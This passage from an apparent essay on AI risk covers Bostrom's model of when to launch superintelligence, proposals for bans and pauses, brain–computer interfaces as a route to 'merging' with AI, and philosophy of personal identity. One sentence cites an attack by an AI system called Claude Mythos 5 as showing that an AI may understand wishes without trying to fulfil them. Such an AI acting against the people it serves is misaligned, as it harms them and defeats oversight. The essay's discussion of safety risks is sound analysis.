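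The gap is partly due to the questions being different, since beating most surgeons at diagnosis and most barristers at argument is harder than matching an ordinary person. Hassabis and Legg can see unreleased systems, but their company benefits when investors and recruits expect AGI soon. The panel had less to gain but answered before the autumn's mathematical results.

Even if the panel is right, the danger is close enough to warrant concern now. Someone who is 30 in 2026 will be 54 in 2050. Those 24 years leave enough time for 15 years of safety work, but not if the work starts a decade late.

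### When is a risky launch worth it?

Delay has risks too. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might find cures for most of what kills them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) therefore compares building one to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because people can stay safe by not playing that game.

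Suppose that the average person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence. With it, Bostrom assumes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent. This gives a life expectancy of 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If launching it kills everyone immediately with probability *x*, it still raises average life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

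which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

The bar is so high because 1,400 years is so long. If superintelligence gave people only 60 years instead of 40, launching would be worthwhile only below 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. In general, the risk has to satisfy

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁) / (*q*₁*m*₀)

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of life before and after. For example, if people got 60 years that were each twice as good as a year now, the bar would be 1 − 40/120, or 67 per cent.

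These formulas assume that people are indifferent to risk when they gamble with years of their life. Few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die immediately. Bostrom also works through versions for people who dislike such gambles, and finds that they should wait somewhat longer but the broad pattern stays the same.

### Why both fast and slow safety work favour an early launch

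Launching now and never launching are not the only choices. In Bostrom's next model, people can wait while safety research reduces the risk by a fixed fraction *g* each year. The best delay is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p*₀ is the risk today and *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). If the result is negative, it is best to launch at once. With a risk of 50 per cent today, the formula gives these delays:

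| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 3% | 4.4 years | 44% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The longest delay in the table is in the middle. This comes from weighing the people a year of waiting would save against those who would lose out by it. About 2.5 per cent of people die in that year. At a 50 per cent risk, half of them would have survived a launch, so waiting deprives about 1.25 per cent of people of their chance of a very long life. If safety work lowers the risk only from 50 per cent to 49.5, waiting saves 0.5 per cent of people and isn't worth it.

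If the work lowers the risk from 50 per cent to 5 in the first year, a short wait is clearly worth it. After two years the risk is 0.5 per cent, so more waiting can lower it by at most that much, while another 2.5 per cent of people die every year. If the risk instead falls by 10 per cent a year, waiting continues to save more lives than it loses for over nine years.

A launch at 44 per cent risk would horrify most people, but it is the best choice by this measure because everyone in the model will soon die anyway.

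### A short pause near the end

Safety research will probably advance at an uneven rate. Before AGI exists, researchers have to practise on weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can examine it under controlled conditions and get its help with the research. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns as researchers solve the easier problems.

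A month of waiting would improve safety most just after AGI becomes possible and before anyone deploys it widely. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to pause at that point for a few months or years. In some, it is also better to hurry beforehand to reach that point sooner. He sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The length of the pause should also depend on what researchers find. In one version, a system's chance of failing a safety test equals its risk of catastrophe. If a system is equally likely to have an 80 per cent risk or a 5 per cent risk, and it passes three tests in a row, the odds are about 107 to 1 that its risk is 5 per cent. If the two possibilities are 20 per cent and 10 per cent, three passes favour the lower risk by only about 1.4 to 1. Such tests can catch a very dangerous system but can't show that a fairly safe one is safe enough. They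 are also useless if a developer has already decided to launch whatever the result.

### What the calculation leaves out

Bostrom deliberately counts only the interests of people alive today. On that basis, human extinction is no worse than the deaths of everyone now living, because the loss of later generations doesn't count. But most people seem to care whether humanity continues, even if they care more about their own children than about strangers in the year 3000.

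Counting future generations can make the best delay much longer. Suppose someone cares only about humanity's survival, and other dangers have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending it each year. Ordinary deaths no longer count against waiting, since other people are born. If the risk from AI starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best delay rises from about 9 years to about 38. Bostrom similarly argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be right if they made extinction less likely. He leaves a full analysis from that viewpoint for later work.

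Medicine might also extend life without superintelligence. If treatments for ageing raised the average time left from 40 years to 200, far fewer people would die during a delay. Under the same formula, again with a 50 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, the best delay would be about 24 years. Bostrom agrees that such breakthroughs could justify longer delays, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are. He expects little help from AI just short of AGI, because new treatments take years to test and to reach most of the world, but anyone more optimistic about medicine has a reason to favour a longer delay.

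The model also assumes that waiting makes AI safer, but it does so only if people use the time well. Risk could rise during a delay if careful developers stopped and careless ones carried on. Every failure in the model means death, although a superintelligence could leave people alive under the permanent rule of whoever controlled it. Some people would consider that worse than dying at 80, while others would prefer it to extinction.

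Finally, a patient can refuse an operation, but nobody could opt out of the launch of such a system. Bostrom acknowledges that the old and the sick have more reason to want an early launch than the young and healthy, who have more to lose. A 20-year-old with 60 good years ahead could fairly object to a stranger consenting for everyone.

### The case for a ban

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban advanced AI everywhere, along with the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom says they consider disaster almost certain if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods.

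They could accept Bostrom's arithmetic and still want the ban. If the risk is 99 per cent, an immediate launch gives people an average of 1 per cent of 1,400 years, or 14 years, well short of 40. At that starting risk, slow safety progress no longer favours an early launch either. Under the formula, the best wait is about 16 years if the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, and more than 35 if it falls by 1 per cent. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how dangerous the first superintelligence would be, a risk that Bostrom's model takes as an input.

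Their proposed treaty has no end date, although they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. They suggest using genetic engineering to produce exceptionally intelligent people who could help make it safe. Those people would need a couple of decades to grow up, so the plan makes sense only if a ban can last that long.

A ban on better chips and algorithms, as well as on training new models, would avoid one problem with narrower bans. Suppose that governments forbid only the training of new models for six years, and that computing power per dollar doubles every two years. When the ban ends, developers can buy eight times as much computing power for the same money, and AI may leap ahead faster than it would have without the ban. The broader ban would prevent this leap, but governments would need to monitor far more laboratories and factories to enforce it.

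### How a pause could do harm

Bostrom warns that enforcement on that scale could push the world towards totalitarian government, and that a temporary ban could become permanent by default. Weaker measures could fail in other ways. If only some countries stopped, the work could move to the least cooperative ones. If a law exempted national security, the work could move from companies to military projects, which are more secretive and more focused on weapons. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and leave people unwilling to accept another when it mattered.

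Bostrom doesn't say how likely these possibilities are, and not all of them apply to every kind of pause. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to give up some of its lead for extra safety work, since this needs no new law or international police and ends naturally when a rival catches up. Two leading countries could also suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle. Countries would have the same temptation to cheat on such agreements as on the proposed limits on capability, but the agreements would require less of them.

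Bostrom puts the current lead at only a few months, so the leader can't pause for long. The pause also has to come at the right time, which METR's measurements suggest may be hard to recognise. If the 27-hour horizon is wrong by a factor of 2.3, a developer could misjudge its position by about four months, and might use up its whole lead by pausing before the period when a pause would help most.

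## Would merging with machines remove the danger?

Advocates of merging want to change people rather than pause the development of machines until people are ready for them. They argue that if human minds join closely enough with machine intelligence, people will share in whatever the machines can do and won't have to compete with them.

Merging could reduce the danger by making people capable enough to supervise the most powerful machines or defend against them. It could also give people and machines the same interests, so that neither had a reason to harm the other.

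### What Kurzweil, Musk and Altman propose

Ray Kurzweil proposes the most literal merger. He describes the cortex as a hierarchy whose upper levels handle more abstract ideas. In his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he expects tiny devices in the brain to connect the top levels to computers in the cloud during the 2030s. The computers would act as extra levels of cortex, and the skull would not limit their size. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports that Kurzweil now advises Subsense, a company developing a brain–computer interface. Kurzweil wants to merge the smartphone with the brain because he thinks separate devices slow people's access to AI.

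Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink, sees merging as a defence. In an interview that Axios' *Elon Musk* summarises, he called AI an "existential threat" and warned that people might end up like gorillas, confined to small corners of a world run by a cleverer species. Neuralink's long-term aim is a "symbiosis" with AI that would keep governments and large companies from monopolising machine intelligence. Musk thinks phones and computers already form an extra but slow layer of the mind. Zheng and Meister quote him complaining that "we have a bandwidth problem" and that fingers are too slow.

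Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, argued in his 2017 essay *The Merge* that two species will fight if both want to be dominant and only one can be, so it would be better for everyone to be on one team. He called merging "probably our best-case scenario" and thought it had already begun. He restated the idea in June 2025, writing that "the merge happens slowly", according to TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*. By May 2026 he was saying that OpenAI wanted to build tools to augment people, not entities to replace them. The Nation (2026) contrasts this statement with the essay.

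Joining two parties doesn't make them agree. When one company buys another, their managers can go on fighting for years. Hudson (2017), in *We're not in the merge*, objected that Altman's plan assumes the machines will want to bring people with them. If the machines are tools with no wishes of their own, there is no second species to make peace with. If they do have wishes, someone still has to solve the alignment problem by making those wishes compatible with human ones.

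### Does using a phone count?

Altman thought the merge could take the form of electrodes in the brain or of everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* also describes merging as a spectrum, one that began with writing or even earlier. Its author expects most people to merge without surgery, through devices like the earphones the author was wearing, which turn down sudden loud noises before they reach the ear.

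Everyday reliance on AI makes people more capable, and it is the only route already open to billions of them. But people can still ignore a chatbot's advice, so they haven't merged with it. Altman's own examples also give reason to doubt that reliance protects people. He wrote that phones tell people what to do, that social media feeds determine how they feel, and that he had become "extremely addicted to the internet". A machine that steers its user this way has gained influence over a person, which is part of the worry about AI.

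A brain–computer interface would connect people to machines more closely, and whole-brain emulation would replace the biological brain. Implants have made the most practical progress, but so far they are meant for medical use.

### What implants can do now

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. He could hardly speak intelligibly. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. When he tries to speak, a program estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound he is attempting. Language models then turn the sounds into likely sentences from a vocabulary of over 125,000 words. He can also move a computer cursor by imagining hand movements.

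Over nearly two years he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present, and he kept a full-time job. He communicated 1,960,163 words at an average of 56 words a minute. Through people trained to understand his speech, he had managed about 7. At 5 characters a word and 1 bit a character, his rate with the implant is

56 × 5 × 1 ÷ 60 ≈ 4.7 bits a second

This is nearly half the rate of a very good typist. It is a wonderful result for someone who had almost lost the ability to talk, but it is still a very low data rate. All his words together come to about 1.2 megabytes, less than a single photograph on many phones.

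The system still makes mistakes. He rated 53 per cent of the sentences completely correct at once and corrected another 13 per cent. One of the failed sentences was about him wanting "the premium waters for the anna doll". When he read sentences aloud from a screen, at about 31 words a minute, the system got more than 99 per cent of the words right. Silent attempts were faster but less accurate. The wires pass through his skin to a cart of computers. His carers take about 20 minutes to set up the cart each day, and it has to stay in the house. Nobody knows yet whether the same design would work as well for other people.

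Neuralink's device is wireless and fits inside the skull. In October 2026 the company announced that a participant with ALS reached 75 words a minute in the first week of use, with errors in 5.8 per cent of the words. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), adds that the company hasn't said what kind of task the participant was doing. The study will include about six people, and its main purpose is to check the implant's safety over 12 months.

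Other teams have had similar results. Dohle, Swanson and colleagues (2025), in *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, reviewed 112 studies and found a record of 78 words a minute, though with a vocabulary of only 1,024 words. Another implant lets people type by trying to move their fingers, and one participant reached 22 words a minute, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. The table converts these speeds at the same 1 bit a character:

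| Way of communicating | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing with an implant | 22 | 1.8 |
| Typing on a phone | 36 | 3.0 |
| Speech implant used at home (Card and colleagues) | 56 | 4.7 |
| Neuralink's speech implant | 75 | 6.3 |
| Fastest speech implant in the review (Dohle and colleagues) | 78 | 6.5 |
| Very good typing | 120 | 10 |
| Ordinary conversation | 160 | 13.3 |

Researchers measure cursor control by how quickly someone picks targets on a screen. Choosing one square from a grid of 196 conveys about 7.6 bits, so the man in Card's study, at 2.9 bits a second, would pick a correct square about every 2.6 seconds. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that a Neuralink participant named Nick exceeded 10 bits a second in his first week, while people with working hands typically manage 8 to 10 with a mouse.

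Implants can already match a hand at moving a cursor, but they don't join a mind to an AI. In *The Merge*, a magazine article with the same title as Altman's essay, Vance writes that Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, would have AI "fused right into his brain". Arbaugh's implant reads the signals for movements he intends and sends them to a computer. This lets him play chess on the computer but doesn't improve his play.

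### Results and plans

More ambitious devices are mostly plans. Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, raised $252 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup*. It hopes to communicate with neurons through molecules and ultrasound, without implanting anything in brain tissue. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) promises "much higher bandwidth" but gives no results. Hypebeast's *OpenAI Leads $252 Million USD Bet on Sam Atlamn's Merge Labs* reports that the company expects its work to take decades and will start with medical uses.

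Constantin (2026) reports in *The pieces are finally in place* that another company, Bridge Neurotech, raised $13.5 million to read the brain with ultrasound and no surgery. A third company, Aleph, presents a detailed image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain, made through the intact skull, in *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026). Aleph wants to infer what neurons are doing from changes in blood flow. It argues that 1,000 electrodes reach at most 0.001 per cent of the brain, whereas thoughts are spread all over it. But blood flow takes a second or more to respond to a burst of spikes, so such a device would cover more of the brain than electrodes do, but with a delay.

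Subsense plans to introduce magnetically controlled particles through the nose and communicate with them using a cap. In September 2026 it was experimenting on mice, and the cap it showed was a non-working mock-up.

### Are the fingers too slow?

Musk argues for implants on the assumption that people think far faster than they can type or speak. Zheng and Meister call this "the Musk illusion". At 10 bits a second, someone could have one of 2^10, or 1,024, possible thoughts in the next second. Because each is available, all of them seem present at once, but the person will have only one. Zheng and Meister suggest that Musk use a telephone instead, because they predict that his brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second however many electrodes the implant had.

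Neuralink's cursor results fit this prediction. The implant bypasses the hand, yet the fastest participant Tesla North mentions is only slightly quicker than an ordinary mouse user. This is weak evidence, though, because the electrodes are in the part of the brain that controls movement, and a device that reads the brain's instructions to the hand might be no faster than the hand. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports Musk's forecast that implants will beat earlier records by orders of magnitude. In 2017 the fastest participant in a Stanford study reached 3.7 bits a second, so speeds have improved about threefold since then.

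The developer Paradromics says its Connexus implant can already transfer much more, and its *Think Fast* gives a rate of over 200 bits a second. But a device with more capacity won't increase how much a person communicates if the person has no more to send.

In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle of Paradromics accepts that people decide slowly. He calculates that a Game Boy screen could display the decisions of 27,624 people at once, at 100 bits a second each. He still wants detailed brain recordings, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read the few characters on a number plate. He also points out that people want to do more with their bodies than give orders. For example, playing basketball by saying "left" and letting a robot throw the ball wouldn't be much fun.

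These are good reasons to build better implants for people who can't move or see, but they are no reason to think an implant would let a healthy person keep up with a machine.

### Could a deeper link bypass speech and reading?

The ten-bit estimate counts only choices, and a brain contains much that its owner hasn't put into words. *Humanity's Next Leap* suggests that an AI with enough brain data might state a person's wishes better than the person can. In its example, someone has an essay in mind whose themes connect to ideas they are only half aware of. The AI would read all the connections, do the research and write the essay in seconds.

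How much could such a link gain? At 10 bits a second, a hundred years of learning comes to less than 4 gigabytes, which a home internet connection of 100 megabits a second could transfer in

4 × 8 × 10^9 ÷ 10^8 = 320 seconds

or a little over five minutes. If a device could read stored memories directly, it could therefore learn more about someone in an afternoon than they could say in a lifetime. The bottleneck on speech isn't a law about every possible connection to a brain.

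But the brain's memories seem to lie in the strengths of about 10^14 synapses, not in a compact file. At 5 bits each, sending all of them over the same connection would take about two months, and nobody knows how to read them in a living person. Electrodes pick up spikes, which show what some neurons are doing at the moment. If Zheng and Meister are right that people absorb little unconsciously, there may also be less hidden material than the proposal assumes.

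Putting knowledge into a brain looks harder still, because no two brains have the same wiring. To teach someone Russian, a device would have to work out which of that person's synapses to change, and by how much.

A deep link also creates a dilemma about safety. If an AI reads a thousand of someone's wishes in a second and drafts a plan for each, the person can check the plans, which will take as long as checking any others, or let the AI go ahead without asking. In the second case, the person is safe only if the AI has understood the wishes and is trying to fulfil them. Faster reading would help the AI understand the wishes but wouldn't make it try to fulfil them, as the attack by Claude Mythos 5 showed.

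People need little bandwidth to stop a machine, since a yes or a no is one bit, but they lack the understanding to choose well between the two. A mathematician could read every word of the Navier–Stokes proof in a day or so and still not see why it works. A cable to the brain that delivered the pages instantly would save that day, but not the months of study that might follow.

### A fast machine with a slow partner

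Even a perfect connection would leave a human brain inside the combined system, and the brain would hold the rest up. Suppose that a job takes a person 100 hours. The person keeps 10 hours of it, such as setting the aims and judging the results, and hands the other 90 to a machine that works 1,000 times faster. The machine finishes its part in 0.09 hours, or about five and a half minutes. The whole job now takes 10.09 hours, so it goes

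100 ÷ 10.09 ≈ 9.9 times

as fast as before. A machine a million times faster would raise this only to just under 10. This is Amdahl's law again. The smaller the person's share, the faster the job:

| Person's share of the work | Speed-up with a machine 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 10% | 9.9 |
| 1% | 91 |
| 0.1% | 500 |
| None | 1,000 |

An implant would help less than one might expect. Suppose the person spends one of the 10 hours typing and reading, and the other nine thinking. An instant connection would save only that one hour, so the job would go 11 times as fast instead of 9.9.

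Anyone in a hurry has a reason to reduce the person's share of the decisions, and removing the person entirely saves the most time. A company whose staff approve every decision its AI makes will be slower than a rival whose staff approve one in a hundred.

A person's slowness doesn't always put a human-machine team at a disadvantage. A researcher can think for 10 hours without delaying anyone while a long experiment runs, and a slower team may still win if the person makes the work better. But in quick contests, such as defending a computer network against an attack, the slow partner is a serious handicap.

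### Do people make the machine's work better?

For a while, human skill still mattered in chess teams that combined people and computers. In 1998, the year after he lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue, the former world champion Garry Kasparov played a public match in which both players used computers. In 2005 two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online tournament that allowed any mixture of people and programs. They used three ordinary computers and beat teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov credited their skill at directing the computers, which he said made up for their weaker chess.

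Many people took this as a model for working with AI, but the advantage didn't last. Chess programs are now so strong that a person who overrules one usually chooses a worse move. Correspondence players are allowed to spend days consulting programs on each move, and nearly all their top games end in draws.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone looked for the same pattern elsewhere. Their 2024 meta-analysis pooled the results of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination did better than people alone, but on average it did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

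The results varied with whether people or the AI did better alone, which matters for merging. When people were better, adding the AI usually helped. In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, but together they reached 90. When the AI was better, adding a person usually made the results worse. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73 per cent, people 55 and the combination 69, because people sometimes overruled the AI when it was right. Teams also did relatively better at creating things, such as text, than at making decisions.

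Those experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so the AI in them was primitive by today's standards. Newer studies mostly fit the pattern. In a 2024 trial, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases. Doctors who could consult the language model GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, barely above the 74 per cent scored by doctors without it. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than that second group.

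In a larger trial, Andrew Bean and colleagues asked 1,298 members of the British public to work out what was wrong in medical scenarios. Language models given the full scenarios named a relevant condition in 95 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than people who used whatever they normally would at home. Some of those using the models left out important symptoms, and others overlooked the right answer when the model suggested it.

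An advocate of merging could fairly cite this trial as evidence. The machine could produce the right answer, but information was lost between it and the person with the problem. A closer connection might have recovered much of the missing 60 points, but so might a chatbot that asked better questions, without surgery. Even a perfect connection would only bring the pair up to the machine's level, which is little use to someone who hopes to supervise or outdo the machine.

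People can also misjudge how much a machine is helping them. METR found in 2025 that 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools, although they thought the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, and later results suggest that they now speed programmers up. Even so, people who merged with machines might make the same kind of mistake about whether the merger was working.

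In some kinds of work, such as choosing research problems, people still have something to add, so a person and a machine together should do better than either alone. But each time AI overtakes people at another skill, a human partner starts to get in the way at one more task where they used to help.

### Copying the whole brain

Whole-brain emulation would replace the slow biological brain with a copy. A copy that ran a thousand times faster than the original could do the brain's 10 hours of the job in 36 seconds. Chalmers points people who want to keep pace toward this route.

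The work involved is enormous. In 2024 researchers at Harvard and Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human cortex, with about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses. The images took up 1.4 million gigabytes. A whole brain has about 1.35 million times the volume, which at that rate comes to

1.4 million × 1.35 million ≈ 1.9 trillion gigabytes

Storage and scanning will get cheaper, but a map of a brain's wiring is not a working copy of the brain. Biologists published the wiring of a small worm with 302 neurons in 1986, and decades later they were still struggling to reproduce its behaviour. The map doesn't show everything that affects how strongly each connection acts. Mapping at this level of detail also requires cutting the tissue into thin slices, so at present nobody could survive it.

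Emulation would give human minds the speed and the ability to be copied that make digital minds so powerful, but it would keep the human architecture. In Vinge's terms, this is weak superhumanity, and a machine with a better design might still be far more capable. Bostrom added in *Superintelligence* that research on emulation might first teach engineers enough about the brain to build an AI that borrows some of its methods without copying any particular person. Such an AI could arrive before the first emulation and have none of a human being's concern for others.

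### Could merging arrive in time?

In a 2018 interview that Axios reported, Musk thought a symbiosis with AI was probably about a decade away. Altman wrote in 2017 that most guesses for a merge fell between 2025 and 2075. Kurzweil's estimate of the 2030s falls early in what remains of that range, and Merge Labs' estimate of decades is later.

Medical testing partly determines how soon people could merge with machines. Dohle and colleagues could find only 80 people who had ever received an implant of this kind for paralysis or loss of speech, and in July 2025 no such device had approval for ordinary clinical use. Neuralink has since passed 30 participants. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that in November 2026 American regulators let the company begin a pivotal trial, the kind that can lead to approval, for people with ALS.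 Approval for healthy people who want to think faster would be separate and harder to get, because they have more to lose from brain surgery and less to gain.

Suppose that 100 people have implants now and that the number doubles every year. A million people would have one by about 2040, and everyone on Earth by about 2053. That is rapid growth for brain surgery, but AI's time horizons have been doubling more than three times as often, and even the cautious expert panel's median forecast is that AI will outperform most professionals by 2050. On this timeline, machines would take over professional work while people were still getting implants that help them type.

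A device that needed no surgery could spread much faster, as earphones did. This is the best reason to take companies such as Merge Labs seriously, although they must first show that they can read thoughts through a skull. AI may also speed up the research, as OpenAI expects. But if merging can't work until a superintelligence helps to develop it, it can't protect anyone when the first superintelligence arrives. At most, people might ask for it during a pause just before wide deployment, when a trustworthy machine could help to design it.

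### What if other machines stay unmerged?

Altman calls for "one team", but nobody proposes to merge every person with every machine. Some people would refuse, some couldn't afford it, and AI companies would keep running systems that aren't merged with anyone, because those are cheaper and faster. The world would then contain merged people, unmerged people and unmerged machines, so more groups would have a reason to fight than before.

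If only some people merged with machines, those without implants might fall as far behind their merged neighbours as Musk fears everyone will fall behind AI. *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that people should be free to refuse, but its author doubts that market forces alone would preserve this freedom. If employers can hire a merged accountant, an ordinary one may have to merge or look for other work.

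People who merged with machines could still do some good in such a world. They might understand AI systems better, notice a dangerous one sooner and invent better ways to align it. Even a modest improvement in the abilities of the few thousand people who work on safety could be worthwhile.

Defence is harder. If an unmerged AI attacks a power grid at 1,000 actions a second, it will take 500 actions in the half second that a merged engineer needs to approve each response. To keep up, the engineer has to let the machine half respond without approval, but an engineer with no implant could switch on the same machine. Either way, the grid will be safe only if that machine is both capable and well aligned.

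Competition would also push developers to drop the human partner. If that makes a system faster, the first developer to do it gains an advantage, much as a developer does by skipping safety tests. Merged systems would survive this pressure only if governments or developers held back unmerged systems with limits that someone could inspect and enforce. Those limits would reduce the danger directly, whether or not anyone had merged.

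## Would a merged person still be the same person, and in control?

Even if governments held back unmerged machines and engineers could connect brains to AI at any speed they liked, merging would protect people only if they survived the process and kept control of the result. A merger that ended them would cause the outcome they had hoped to avoid.

### One per cent a month

Philosophers often ask whether a person would survive merging by imagining the most gradual kind. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagines a man whose brain is replaced with silicon circuits, 1 per cent each month for 100 months. Each circuit does exactly what the part it replaced did. Surgeons would have to replace his 86 billion neurons at about 330 a second, day and night, so nobody will try this soon.

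Chalmers concludes that Dave would most probably stay fully conscious throughout, where being conscious means that there is something it is like to be him. He considers two other possibilities. If Dave's consciousness vanished suddenly, a single tiny part must have made the difference between being conscious and not, which seems very unlikely. If it faded, Dave might at some stage see only in black and white while sincerely describing a red sunset, because the circuits would keep his behaviour the same. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that anyone could be so wrong about his own experience.

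Some people blinded by brain damage insist that they can see, so errors on this scale are possible. But their damage also affects how they judge their own condition, whereas Dave's judgement would work as well as ever. The argument is weaker where it assumes that a circuit can copy everything relevant about a neuron, which nobody has shown.

Even if Dave is still conscious, he might be a different person. Chalmers argues that replacing 1 per cent of a brain with silicon doesn't turn one person into another, so Dave is still Dave after the first month. The same is true of each later month, so he is still Dave when his brain is all silicon. Anyone who disagrees has to say in which month Dave died, or accept that survival comes in degrees and he died gradually.

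A different case suggests that copying a brain might not preserve the person. Suppose that a scanner copies Dave into a computer and leaves his brain unharmed. Most people would say the man with the brain is Dave and keeps the house. If the copy isn't Dave while the brain exists, it is hard to see how destroying the brain could turn the copy into him. Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual replacement but would hesitate before a scan that destroyed his brain. According to Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Altman has signed up with a company to have his brain uploaded when he dies, which is riskier than gradual replacement.

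Philosophers haven't settled whether a merged person would still be the same person. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey that asked 931 philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Of those surveyed, 38 per cent leaned towards saying the traveller survives and 31 per cent towards saying the traveller doesn't.

Dave's case also leaves out the purpose of merging, because exact replacements would make him no cleverer. To keep pace with machines he would need parts that work differently, and then small changes could add up. If each month's upgrade altered 1 per cent of the traits he still had from the start, then after 100 months he would keep

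0.99^100 ≈ 37 per cent

of them. Chalmers thinks a person could survive even a complete change of architecture if each stage were reasonably continuous with the last. People also change a good deal between 12 and 20, and nobody holds a funeral for the 12-year-old.

### A pattern, a living body or neither

Kurzweil thinks a person is a pattern. Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, quotes him as saying "I am principally a pattern that persists in time". On this view, a person stays the same when silicon replaces their neurons, just as a tune stays the same when a violin takes over from a piano.

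Identifying a person with a pattern is a problem because patterns can have many copies. Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that if a person could be uploaded, there could be as many instances of that person as there are copies of a book. Suppose two computers run Dave's pattern, and one Dave commits a burglary while the other is at the dentist. They can't be the same person, because only one of them is guilty. Digital minds are so powerful because they are easy to copy, but this also makes it harder to say who they are.

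Others hold that a person is a living thing and survives only as long as the brain or body does. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, defend the related view that only living bodies that actively maintain themselves have experiences. They are writing about AI, but if they are right, an all-silicon Dave would only imitate a person. The view can allow for bodies constantly replacing their own molecules, because the living body does the replacing itself. It is harder to apply to a Dave who is half silicon and half alive. Bekkers and Ciaunica also assume that experience is a basic feature of nature, which many scientists reject.

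The philosopher Derek Parfit thought whether someone remains the same person matters much less than people suppose. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, he imagines a patient whose brain cells all have a fatal defect. Surgeons can replace them with healthy duplicates in 100 operations, each replacing a hundredth of the brain, or they can remove all the old cells before putting in any new ones. If survival requires the same brain to continue, the patient lives in the first case and dies in the second. Yet the patient ends up with the same new cells in the same places either way, and Parfit thought the order of the surgeons' work couldn't matter as much as life and death.

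Parfit thinks that what matters is mostly *psychological continuity*, the way memories, intentions and character carry on from one day to the next. Once we know how much continuity there will be, asking whether the patient will "really" be the same person is like asking whether a stereo with half its parts replaced is the same stereo. His conclusion in *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons* is just as unsettling for people who never have surgery. They want some deeper fact to make tomorrow's person them, but he thinks no such fact exists even in ordinary life, so ordinary survival is about as bad as being destroyed and having a replica.

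This should only partly comfort someone about to merge, because the surgeons in Parfit's example use new cells, not devices. Parfit also says that whether a creature is conscious is never just a question of words. If silicon can't support consciousness, a patient with a silicon brain has lost everything, however well their memories carry on.

Weir argues that people who want to live on as machines face a dilemma. If a person is only a pattern, Parfit's arguments suggest that survival matters less than they thought, so they have less reason to want it. If survival matters as much as they feel it does, a person must be more than a pattern, and they have no good reason to expect the extra part to be transferred to a computer along with the pattern.

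The philosopher Ernest Sosa replies to the first half of the dilemma that someone who loves cubes, and then learns that a cube is just a solid with six square faces, should start to value such solids rather than give up on cubes. Weir compares it to valuing amethyst as a charm against drunkenness and then learning that it is ordinary violet quartz. Weir's comparison seems fairer to the many people who have always believed that they are more than a pattern. But the dilemma mainly matters for people who would merge to live longer. Someone who merged to protect their children from a dangerous machine would have a good reason to do so, even if the person who woke up afterwards was someone else.

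### Schneider's warning

The philosopher Susan Schneider draws a practical lesson from these disagreements. In an interview with Horgan in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, she imagines a shop in 2040 called the Center for Mind Design. It sells one upgrade that gives customers a savant's skill at mathematics and another that gives them a Zen master's calm. It may soon sell a bundle called Merge, which moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years.

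Even if the surgery is medically safe, Merge could destroy the customer in two ways. A person may need a working brain to exist, in which case replacing too much of it would kill them. Schneider calls this danger "brain drain". Or microchips may be unable to support consciousness, in which case the customer's experience would dwindle or stop. Nobody would notice in either case, because whatever was left would keep saying it felt fine.

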